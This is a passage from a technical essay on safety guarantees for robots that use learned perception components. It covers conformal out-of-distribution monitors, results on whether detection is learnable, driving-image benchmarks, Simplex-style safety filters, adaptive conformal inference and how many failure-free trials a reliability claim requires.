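A small p-value means few calibration scenes were as unusual as the new one. If the monitor rejects every scene with a p-value of 5% or less, it rejects a familiar scene with probability at most 5%, by the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction. With 1,000 calibration scenes, the monitor rejects a scene when 49 or fewer of them score as high or higher.

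A 5% false alarm rate is high for a robot that checks one scene per second, because it would stop three times a minute on average. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour requires a limit of 1/3,600. With n calibration scenes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the engineers would need at least 3,599 of them. The stricter limit also raises the threshold, so the monitor accepts more new scenes.

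None of this determines m, because the 1,000 calibration scores include none from new scenes. Snow might give every picture a very high score, and m would then be close to zero. A thin chain across the pavement might leave the scores distributed as before, and the monitor would then accept about 95% of the scenes with a chain.

Watching the rejection rate during deployment is of limited help, because the same rejection rate can go with very different bounds on the unsafe rate. If the false alarm rate is 5%, the monitor rejects 12% of all scenes when 10% of scenes are new and it accepts a quarter of them, but also when 20% are new and it accepts 60% of them. With f at 80%, the unsafe rate is at most 2.9% in the first case and 10.4% in the second.

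People can tell the two cases apart by examining a random sample of the accepted scenes and counting the new kinds, but like the audit of a declared radius, this describes only the past. One open challenge that Hodge and colleagues list is estimating how often a system will leave its design conditions (q in the formula) and how well it will perform there (f).

### When detection is possible

A better algorithm cannot remove this uncertainty in general. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that receives samples of familiar inputs only and must then separate them from new ones. They weight its errors as the contract does:

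risk = (1 − q) · (share of familiar inputs rejected) + q · (share of new inputs accepted).

Detection is learnable for a class of possible situations if some method, given enough samples, brings this risk close to its minimum in every one of them. Zhen Fang and others introduced this framework in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and showed that perfect detection is impossible in general when new inputs can coincide with familiar ones. They also found an impossibility result for detectors of limited complexity when the two never coincide. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the second result to detectors of any complexity, even if the number of samples may depend on the situation. For any finite sample, infinitely many pairs of familiar and new distributions remain possible, and no single rule suits all of them.

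They then ask which further assumptions make detection learnable.

| Assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| New and familiar inputs never coincide | No |
| New inputs are always more than a distance τ from familiar ones | Yes |
| The two never coincide, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Yes |
| The two never coincide, and familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions |
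| The two never coincide, and familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes, but no fixed sample size is enough for every case |

A fixed sample size is enough if the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size and there is either a minimum distance or a smooth density.

Several of these positive results use a very cautious method, which accepts an input only if no situation in the class could have produced both the samples and that input as a new one. Under the minimum-distance assumption, it accepts exactly the inputs within τ of a calibration case. The share m is then zero by construction, and false alarms become rarer as more samples fill the gaps. The number of samples needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, as it does for the radius from sampling theory.

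The distance τ plays a similar role to the radius. A radius limits how far the whole distribution can move, while τ sets a minimum for how different each new input must be. For the robot, τ is just as hard to justify. In raw pixels, sunshine changes a picture much more than a thin chain does, so a monitor with a τ small enough to reject the chain would also reject the same street in sunshine, unless the calibration set contained a very similar sunny picture. In embeddings, the chain may not change the distance at all.

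Defenders of detection argue that real shifts are easier to detect than those the impossibility theorems allow for. Fang (2024) observes in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that some conditions of the theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for detection in some practical settings. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors do well on benchmarks because the data have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and new inputs. This defence is fair for a monitor that detects snow or fog, because engineers can examine in advance how these affect the images. It is weaker for open-ended shift, because a benchmark contains only the new inputs that its designers thought to include.

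### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of new inputs would not quite meet the contract's requirements. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the most popular detectors, which use a trained classifier's uncertainty or its internal features. Some of these methods treat high uncertainty as a sign that an input is new, and others treat a large distance between features as that sign. Neither measure is equivalent to novelty, so some errors are irreducible. For example, a classifier may be uncertain about a blurred figure in a doorway although the calibration set contains many such figures, and it may classify a new object confidently. Larger models, more data, better uncertainty estimates and training on examples of unusual inputs do not remove this mismatch. Li, Lu and colleagues also find that generative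 models have fundamental limitations of their own.

A safety engineer is concerned with whether a robot acts on a wrong label, and the scenes where this happens overlap only in part with the new inputs that detectors are meant to recognise. Hodge and colleagues find that some researchers treat "out-of-distribution" and "unsafe" as the same thing and use a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. However, an autonomous system can handle an unknown situation safely, and a model can fail on a familiar input because it never learned that case properly. They also point out that a system that is correct 99% of the time may still create serious hazards in the remaining 1%.

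Suppose again that 10% of scenes are new, but that the component labels 90% of those correctly. A perfect novelty detector would reject all the new scenes, so 90% of its rejections would stop the robot needlessly. It would also accept the 1% of familiar scenes that the component gets wrong. Broad pretraining increases this mismatch between novelty and error, because a foundation model may be right about many inputs that the calibration set lacks.

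A monitor that uses the component's uncertainty therefore suits the contract better than Li, Lu and colleagues' criticism might suggest. Rejecting the blurred figure in the doorway is a mistake if the aim is to find new inputs, but it may prevent a collision. Confident errors remain a problem, and a confidence threshold can miss its target after a shift, as in the language-model transfers described earlier.

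Engineers can respond by training the monitor to predict failure instead of novelty, but this requires examples of failures, and the monitor may not recognise new kinds. Experiments with both types of monitor give some idea of how large m can be.

### Monitoring driving images

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of foundation models as novelty detectors for driving. They used four families of pretrained vision models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO) to compute embeddings of the training images in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They then compared five ways of scoring a new image, including its average similarity to the training embeddings and a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a network that learns to convert the embeddings reversibly into a standard bell-shaped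 distribution, which is then used to calculate how probable a new embedding is.

The tests mixed unused Cityscapes pictures with pictures of road hazards, artificial objects and bad weather. The main measure is the share of shifted pictures that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal ones. This is m at a 5% false alarm rate, and a monitor that guessed at random would score 95%. The table gives the results for a normalizing flow with one version of each of three encoders.

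| Shift | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Artificial objects | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |

With q at 10%, f at 80% and p at 1%, Grounding DINO's 35% in real rain would give an unsafe rate of at most 3.7%, and DINOv2's 58% would give 5.5%. The choice of encoder could therefore determine whether the robot meets its contract. But the encoders' ranking depends on the shift. CLIP did better than Grounding DINO in real rain and fog, and much worse with artificial objects.

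The scoring rule matters as much as the encoder. When average similarity replaced the normalizing flow, Grounding DINO's monitor accepted 83% of the pictures with artificial objects instead of 2%. The researchers could identify the best combination of encoder and scoring rule because they had the shifted pictures. An engineer who has only familiar pictures can measure false alarms for every combination but cannot rank the combinations by m. In an earlier version of the paper, Keser and colleagues describe choosing the threshold with a few examples of both normal and shifted inputs, so this step also requires shifted inputs in advance.

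Older detectors did far worse on these tests. One using the energy score, a measure computed from a classifier's raw outputs, accepted 97% to 99% of the shifted pictures, slightly more than random guessing would. Another, based on gradients inside the network, accepted only 6% of the pictures with heavy fog but 94% of those with artificial objects. Broad pretraining also helped with unfamiliar objects. A monitor whose encoder was the same type but trained only on ImageNet accepted 53% of the pictures with artificial objects, compared with 2% for Grounding DINO.

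The high acceptance rates in light fog may be harmless, because thin haze may cause few errors. The contract depends on the product of m and f, and these tests measure only m. A separate test comes closer to measuring the product. Keser and colleagues trained networks on Cityscapes to outline objects such as cars and people, then applied them to pictures from Indian roads and discarded the pictures that their monitor scored as most unusual. They measured the overlap between predicted and correct outlines, averaged over object types.

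| Pictures kept | Overlap, ResNet-50 | Overlap, ResNet-101 | Overlap, MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

The overlap improved for all three networks at every step, so unusual pictures tend to be harder. But discarding three quarters of the pictures raised the overlap by only four to six percentage points. A robot that stopped for three scenes in four would still receive poor outlines for the rest. The test is demanding because even the most typical Indian pictures come from a different country than the training data. But a robot in a new city would face the same problem.

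### Predicting failure during a task

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by DARPA's SAFRON programme, presents a monitor that can watch a robot arm throughout an attempt and raise an alarm before the arm fails. It builds on an earlier method called SAFE, in which a small network reads the hidden state of a vision-language-action model (the numbers inside the model just before its output) and estimates, at every time step, the risk that the attempt will fail. Conformal prediction uses successful calibration runs to set a threshold for each time step, so that only a chosen share of successful attempts should trigger an alarm.

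That threshold is valid only if calibration and deployment runs are alike. Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by adding objects to the scene, rewording the instructions and rerunning the robot model. Their method, SAFECAST, uses these extra runs to train the risk estimator and set the threshold. They tested it in simulation on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, and on a physical arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions.

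The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of failures the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The scores are averages over false alarm settings between 10% and 90%.

| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
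| SAFECAST, extra runs in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The extra runs improved on SAFE in all four settings. With π0 on the physical arm, however, predicting failure every time scored a higher F1 than any version of the monitor at every false alarm setting tested. This shows that the monitor was poor at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Constant alarms still aren't a sensible policy, because frequent alarms raise F1 when most attempts fail, and a robot that always stops is useless.

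At the 10% setting, SAFECAST's F1 for π0 was 0.90 in simulation but only 0.30 on the physical arm. The F1 for a monitor that always raises an alarm implies that about 58% of the physical attempts failed. At that failure rate, an F1 of 0.30 means SAFECAST caught between 18% and 31% of the failures, if we treat the averaged score as the result of a single test. The calibration data were also limited, with only 23 successful runs of π0 on the physical arm.

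Rajaprakash and colleagues found that training the monitor on a wider range of changes pooled together, including lighting and texture, generally worked less well than using only extra objects and rewordings. They acknowledge that the monitor may perform worse under changes unlike the ones they collected, and that the method does not restore the formal conformal guarantee under arbitrary shift. SAFECAST is right to target failure, but its value of m still depends on how closely the extra runs resemble deployment.

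### Shared blind spots

In the formula for the unsafe rate, f is the component's failure rate on the new scenes that the monitor accepts. Multiplying m by the failure rate on all new scenes instead is correct only if the component's failures are unrelated to the monitor's decisions.

Suppose 10% of scenes are new, the component mislabels half of them, and the monitor accepts half of them. If mislabelling and acceptance are independent, a quarter of the new scenes are both accepted and mislabelled, and the unsafe rate is at most 0.9% + 2.5% = 3.4%. If the monitor accepts exactly the new scenes that the component mislabels, the rate can reach 5.9%. If it accepts exactly the other half, the rate is at most 0.9%. Measuring the mislabelling and acceptance rates separately is therefore not enough to determine whether the robot meets its contract.

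Using similar pretrained encoders in the monitor and the component makes them more likely to fail on the same input. For example, if the encoders fail to register a thin chain, both the monitor and the component would miss it. Hodge and colleagues describe a related problem, the "feature gap", in which an unfamiliar object may differ greatly in meaning from anything in the training data yet have a similar texture or shape. They note that building the detector into the component saves computing time but ties the detector's performance closely to the component's, whereas a separate detector can provide an independent check.

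SAFECAST reads the robot model's hidden states, so the monitor misses anything they leave out. But it has information about how the model interpreted the scene, which a separate encoder lacks. The monitors in Keser and colleagues' tests don't need access to the component, so engineers can choose a different encoder for each. Different encoders trained on similar web images may still share blind spots. A sensor that works on another principle, such as a laser scanner, is more independent, although it might also miss a thin chain.

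Engineers can measure the overlap for known shifts. For snow, they run the component and the monitor on the same snowy pictures and count those that the monitor accepts and the component mislabels. Dividing this count by the number of pictures gives the product mf without assuming independence. The York review favours using several kinds of monitoring at once, which would reduce the chance that all of them miss the same error. For inputs that nobody has sampled, the product remains unknown and can be as high as 1.

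### The fallback as part of the guarantee

So far, the calculation has treated every rejection as safe. A robot that stops on a wide pavement probably is safe, but one that stops halfway across a road is not. If the monitor rejects a share R of all scenes and the fallback ends badly in a share u of those, the complete bound is

unsafe rate ≤ (1 − q)p + qmf + Ru.

In the original example, the monitor rejects half of the new scenes and 5% of the familiar ones, so R is 9.5%. If the fallback goes wrong in 1% of rejections, the total rises from 4.9% to just under 5.0%; at 2%, it reaches 5.1% and the robot breaks its contract. False alarms therefore affect safety as well as convenience, because each one relies on the fallback.

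Stopping is not an option for a drone in the air. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, present FORTRESS, a system that plans what a robot should do after a monitor raises an alarm. It assumes that a monitor already exists. Large models are too slow to consult in an emergency, so FORTRESS does most of the reasoning beforehand:

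1. During normal operation, a vision-language model looks for places that match a description of a safe fallback, such as an empty flat roof, and the system stores their coordinates.
2. A language model lists about ten dangers for the surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
3. For each danger, the system compares its text embedding with the embeddings of many safe scene descriptions, and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for how similar a safe description may be.
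4. After an alarm, a planner looks for a path to one of the stored places. It avoids obstacles and any area whose description is too similar to a danger. If it finds no safe path, it tries another place.

On the drone's small onboard computer, finding places to land took 5.8 seconds and listing the dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the language model. After the alarm, checking a description for danger took about 0.01 seconds and planning the path took 1.3 seconds. A drone flying at ten metres per second would travel about 13 metres during planning, so the guarantee must also cover that interval.

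In simulation, FORTRESS produced safe plans more often than two earlier methods. How well it detected danger depended heavily on the text embedding model. On descriptions recorded by a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best of the three reported embedding models detected 82% of the dangerous situations and correctly passed 98% of the safe ones. Another detected only 51% of the dangerous situations there, but 83% in an artificial test about road vehicles.

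Ganai and colleagues calibrate the thresholds on safe descriptions, so, as with the monitor's thresholds, the calibration controls how often the system avoids a safe place but not how often it enters a dangerous one. They prove that the drone follows its plan closely enough to meet the safety conditions, but whether those conditions keep it safe depends on the descriptions and thresholds. Their method also relies on handwritten fallback strategies and fixed landing places, and they leave moving goals, such as a gap in traffic, to future work. A foundation model in the fallback can handle more situations than a fixed rule, but its errors on new inputs become part of u.

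### Rejections that arrive together

An operator cannot infer from an average rejection rate how many robots will need help at once. Suppose a company runs 200 delivery robots and its monitors reject 3% of scenes over a year. If the rejections are independent, about six robots need help at any moment, and a small team of remote operators can help them. But the same 3% could come entirely from eleven days of snow, during which all 200 robots stop.

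The second pattern is likely whenever the cause affects a whole city, such as weather, a festival or a faulty update to the cameras. The robots run the same component and monitor, so a change that makes one robot reject its scenes will probably make the others reject theirs. If ten operators each need five minutes per robot, the last of the 200 waits 100 minutes. Meanwhile, the stopped robots may block pavements and crossings.

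The value of u then depends on how many robots have stopped. In a trial with one robot, the fallback might go wrong in 1% of rejections because an operator always responds within a minute, but this figure doesn't apply when operators take more than an hour. More capable fallbacks can have a similar problem. FORTRESS plans for one robot, so if several drones received an alarm at the same time, they might all choose the same empty roof.

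Hodge and colleagues observe that most detection research examines how unusual data affect the learned component, and much less of it examines the effects on the rest of the system. For a fleet, the engineers would have to test the fallback with every robot rejecting its scenes at once, and state in the contract how many simultaneous rejections the operators can handle. Calling the robots back to the depot when snow is forecast would avoid many of these rejections, but not those caused by a sudden fault that affects every camera.

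## Guarantees that make no claim about the input distribution

Without any limit on the shift, a guarantee would have to cover every possible input, and the delivery robot's labelling component has already failed on four scenes. A simpler part of the robot may still support such a guarantee. Braking code is short enough to prove correct, and the proof can cover every label the vision-language model might produce. Engineers can also control the average error over a long run of scenes, or argue from a long record without accidents.

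### Overriding unsafe commands

Runtime assurance places a simple, verified mechanism between an unverified controller and the motors. The mechanism passes on safe commands and overrides the others. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) gives the example of an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, until an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system had to predict the flight path, but it did not need any information about what was wrong with the pilot.

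The Simplex architecture, a common design, has an unverified high-performance controller, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update them during operation. A safety filter is a related design that adjusts an unsafe command instead of handing over control.

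Both designs need a safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can avoid a violation for all future time. This set is smaller than the set of states where no violation has occurred yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, that has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

The proof holds whatever the learned component outputs, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they replace the model. This helps if a supplier updates the vision-language model every few months, because each update would otherwise require a new calibration. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also replaces the advance proof for the backup controller with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network.

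### One step of the robot's filter

Suppose the robot can always brake at 1 m/s² or more, and its filter checks commands ten times a second. At a speed of v metres per second, the robot can stop within v²/2 metres. The safe set therefore contains every state in which the distance d to the nearest obstacle is at least v²/2.

The robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, and its laser scanner measures 1.20 metres to an obstacle. It needs 1.125 metres to stop, so it is inside the safe set with 7.5 centimetres to spare. The vision-language model has labelled the obstacle "shadow", and the planner commands a constant speed. The filter then works as follows:

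1. It predicts the result of the command. After 0.1 seconds, the robot would be 1.05 metres from the obstacle and would still need 1.125 metres to stop.
2. This state is outside the safe set, so the filter rejects the command.
3. It looks for the acceleration u closest to the planner's that keeps the robot inside the safe set, which requires (1.5 + 0.1u)²/2 ≤ 1.05 − 0.005u. The answer is −0.49, so the robot brakes at 0.49 m/s².
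4. It repeats the calculation 0.1 seconds later with a new measurement.

A Simplex monitor would brake at the full 1 m/s² in step 3. Full braking is always a safe choice, because it shortens the stopping distance by exactly as much as the robot travels. After 0.1 seconds, the robot would have 1.055 metres left and need 0.98 to stop, again with 7.5 centimetres to spare. A robot that starts inside the safe set can therefore always avoid a stationary obstacle, and the proof does not depend on the label.

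Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching between commands. Simplex gives the learned controller only as much freedom as the certified region allows. If the engineers could certify only half of the robot's real braking power, it would start braking twice as far from obstacles as necessary.

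The proof also depends on physical assumptions. On ice that halves the braking power, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop instead of 1.125. If pedestrians may walk towards it at 1 m/s, it needs a further 1.5 metres even on dry ground, because it takes 1.5 seconds to stop. With a pedestrian 1.20 metres away, it could travel no faster than 0.84 m/s. These worst-case values are easier to defend than a radius for photographs, since engineers can measure braking on the worst surface they intend to allow. But more cautious values make the robot move more slowly on a busy pavement.

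The filter doesn't cover everything the robot should do. A robot that labels a toddler "bollard" and passes ten centimetres away satisfies the filter, although the planner would have kept a greater distance if it had been given the label "person". Some hazards are also hard to express as distances. Ganai and colleagues give the example of a person on a ladder, whom it is dangerous for a robot to approach even though a person and a ladder are each harmless alone.

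### The state estimate

In the example, the filter relied on the scanner's measurement of 1.20 metres. If the scanner overestimates distances by up to ten centimetres, the robot may have ten centimetres less than it needs to stop and can hit the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s. Engineers can prevent this by subtracting ten centimetres from every measurement, provided they know the error is never larger.

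A robot's distance scanner may be reliable for walls but miss a thin chain entirely. It reports the distance to whatever is behind the chain, which could be 20 metres away. The safety filter calculates correctly from that distance and lets the robot drive into the chain. Filters often use a control barrier function, a formula such as d − v²/2, for distance d and speed v, that stays positive inside the safe set. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) points out that such a function does not by itself determine whether the state estimate is valid.

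The engineers could use the vision-language model to look for chains. The proof would then show that the robot stops for every chain the model detects. But the number of chains the model misses depends on the scenes the robot encounters, so the engineers would again need a claim about the input distribution.

They could also compare several sources. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception rather than control, on the principle that different algorithms or sensors share fewer failures. Two sources may still miss the same obstacle, however, as a monitor and a component may. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that developers of such safeguards report details including the safe set, the sensors it depends on and the maximum delay. For the delivery robot, such a report would show that the proof depends on the scanner.

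### Filters around vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEGIS, a filter for robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the most critical obstacle. An object detector locates it in the image, and depth cameras provide its shape. AEGIS then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper, and adjusts each command as little as possible to keep the ellipsoids apart.

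Hu and colleagues prove that their filter will keep the gripper from ever touching the obstacle, provided that the vision-language model has chosen the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. In 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the arm's path, the π0.5 model avoided collisions 17.1% of the time without the filter and 68.9% with it. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. They also note that the filter protects only the gripper, so other parts of the arm sometimes hit something.

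*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS to the wrist and forearm and tracks moving obstacles. Across six simulated conditions, its filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. A collision here means that the obstacle moved more than a millimetre from where it should be. If only recorded contacts with the robot are counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a small physical arm, the filter cut contacts from 11 in 16 attempts to 3 in 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

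They also measured how much protection imperfect perception costs. In the condition shown here, the obstacle moved 300 millimetres during the task.

| Filter's information about the obstacle | Collisions | Task completed without collision |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| Position measured once, at the start | 30.3% | 45.5% |
| Cameras, with tracking | 22.4% | 56.4% |
| Exact shape and motion from the simulator | 18.4% | 60.1% |

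Perfect information prevented only another four percentage points of collisions, so imperfect perception can't be the whole explanation. The filter leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, only approximates how the guarded parts will move, and doesn't account for the obstacle's motion between updates. When it finds no command that satisfies its conditions, the arm carries out the model's original command. The delivery robot's proof worked because full braking was always available, and this arm has no equivalent. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore describe the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

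In six of 624 episodes, the filter guarded the wrong object because its vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name. The averages do not show this failure. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) presents a filter guided by the robot model's own attention. This filter needs no separate model to name obstacles, but it may miss an object for the same reason that the robot model does.

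Filters can also push the component into unfamiliar situations. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm to heights rare in the model's training data, where the model behaved erratically and didn't finish the task. AEGIS raised the overall average success rate but reduced it from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by training the model on more varied demonstrations. Engineers who calibrate a component before adding the filter may therefore have used the wrong distribution, even if nothing outside the robot changes.

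### Controlling the average error

With adaptive conformal inference, engineers control the average error over a long period instead of the error on the next case. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from split conformal prediction but change the error level after every case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t)).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and err(t) is 1 if the reported set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The threshold for case t is the 1 − α(t) quantile of the calibration scores. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.009, which enlarges the next set, and a correct set raises it by 0.001.

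For any sequence of T cases,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γ · T).

If α(1) is also 10%, the right-hand side is 0.091 after 1,000 cases and 0.0091 after 10,000. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 19.1% over the first 1,000 cases, but it must lie between 9.1% and 10.9% over the first 10,000. These bounds hold however the inputs change, even if they include kinds nobody has seen before.

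The proof is short. If α(t) falls below 0, the method reports every possible answer, so it cannot miss and α(t) must rise again. If α(t) goes above 1, it reports no answer, so it must miss and α(t) falls. Hence α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ · (T · α − number of misses),

and since the left-hand side is limited, so is the difference between the number of misses and its target.

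The robot can meet this guarantee in heavy snow while learning nothing useful from its camera. Suppose the correct label on every snowy scene has a worse score than any calibration case. Starting from α(t) = 0.1, the robot misses 12 times in a row, and α(t) drops to −0.008. From then on, it reports every label it knows for eight or nine scenes, then reports a smaller set and misses, and repeats this for as long as the snow lasts. The long-run miss rate is 10%, as guaranteed. A rule that ignores the pictures and reports every label for nine scenes and none for the tenth meets the same target.

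*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. The guarantee doesn't limit the chance of a miss on the next scene, and misses may cluster where they do the most harm. For example, if 10% of scenes are at road crossings, every miss could occur there.

The method has worked well on less extreme shifts. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage over two-year periods differed from 90% by about as much as one would expect from chance alone, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With a fixed error level, coverage strayed far from the target on several of the stocks. They used a step size of γ = 0.005, since a larger step adapts faster to a shift but makes the size of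 the prediction sets less stable.

### The cost of a tight average

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that controlling the average miss rate too tightly makes individual predictions worse when the data aren't shifting. Suppose the data are stable and the threshold is exactly right, so that each case has a 10% chance of a miss. The number of misses over T cases still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.09 · T), which is 30 for 10,000 cases and 300 for a million.

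In the example above, the bound keeps the number of misses within 91 of its target, however long the run. Over a million cases, the method therefore has to offset chance variation in the number of misses by reporting sets that are too large after an unlucky spell and too small after a lucky one.

Gui and colleagues consider methods that keep the gap between average and target error below κ/T^β on every sequence of T steps, where κ is a constant and a larger β means tighter control. For stable data, they add up how far the coverage probability is from its target at each step. With the best possible method, this total grows like √T if β is at most 1/2, the same rate as for split conformal prediction, and like T^β if β is larger.

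With a constant step size, adaptive conformal inference has β = 1, so its coverage keeps fluctuating. Gui and colleagues instead use split conformal prediction and override it only when the average is about to leave the permitted range. Their method achieves the best possible growth rate. With β = 1/2 and κ = 1, the permitted gap after 10,000 cases is one percentage point, close to the 0.91 points in the earlier example.

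### Delayed, missing and wrong feedback

Every update requires the correct answer, which is much easier to get for some components than for others. If the robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, it can measure the true position two seconds later. The labelling component usually has no such way to get the correct answer, so the rule cannot run unless people label scenes.

Even a two-second delay in feedback weakens the guarantee. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that a delay of τ steps splits the rule into τ separate sequences, each updating once every τ steps. For a robot that makes ten such forecasts a second, a two-second delay is 20 steps. Applying Gibbs and Candès's bound to each sequence multiplies the permitted gap by 20, so after 10,000 forecasts it is 18.2 percentage points instead of 0.91. Reducing it to 0.91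 takes 200,000 forecasts, or about five and a half hours of driving.

El Halabi and Brandt also compare the delay with how long past errors remain informative. In their simulations, the ratio of the two predicted performance well for one simple kind of time dependence but less well for others. A two-second delay may do little harm if rain affects the forecasts for an hour, but it makes the feedback nearly useless against a change that lasts one second.

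Other recent variants handle incomplete feedback. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, keep the long-run coverage guarantee when some feedback never arrives. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can track only a limited number of predictions while waiting for feedback on them. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the method decides when to request feedback. Its expected regret, meaning how much worse it does on average than the best fixed choice in hindsight, grows no faster than T^(2/3).

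For the delivery robot, requesting answers would mean sending selected pictures to people for labelling. The company might prefer to have a larger vision-language model label them. The rule would then control how often the robot's labels disagree with the larger model's, and mistakes that both models make would count as successes. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies feedback that is sometimes wrong, but to find out how often the larger model is wrong on new scenes, engineers have to test it on them.

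### How many failure-free trials a low failure rate takes

Engineers sometimes cite a long record without failures instead of using these methods. The calculation that gave a minimum of 59 calibration cases for 95% coverage also gives the required length of that record. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below p, engineers need n failure-free trials, where (1 − p)^n is at most 5%. This means 2,995 trials for a rate below one in 1,000 and about 3 billion for a rate below one in a billion.

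In aviation, Hobbs and colleagues cite a requirement that the worst failures be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure. That is about 342,000 years of flight, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying day and night.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish rates this low. They also rejected the popular shortcut of combining separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, both fail together once in a million cases only if their failures are independent. Experiments with separately written programs had cast doubt on this assumption, and confirming the joint rate directly would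 take 3 million trials.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and also considered what a good record implies about the future. Suppose someone starts with no view about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

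t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This is only 50% when t equals t₀. Littlewood and Strigini also examined evidence from good engineering practice and from models of a system's structure. They found that combining the different kinds of evidence raises the reliability one can demonstrate, but not to the required levels.

The delivery robot's requirements are more modest, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose its engineers want to show that it injures someone less than once per million hours. A fleet of 200 robots working ten hours a day accumulates 730,000 hours a year, so the company would need just over four years without an injury, or about six and a half years in total if one injury occurred. Strictly, the count also restarts with each new version of the vision-language model.

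Like the robot's calibrated failure rate, such a record supports a claim about the future only if the trials are independent draws from the distribution of inputs the system will receive later. This assumption may be easy to miss because nobody has to choose a radius. It matters more when the claimed failure rate is lower, because the breakdown radius can never exceed the tolerated failure rate.

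### Safety arguments with monitored assumptions

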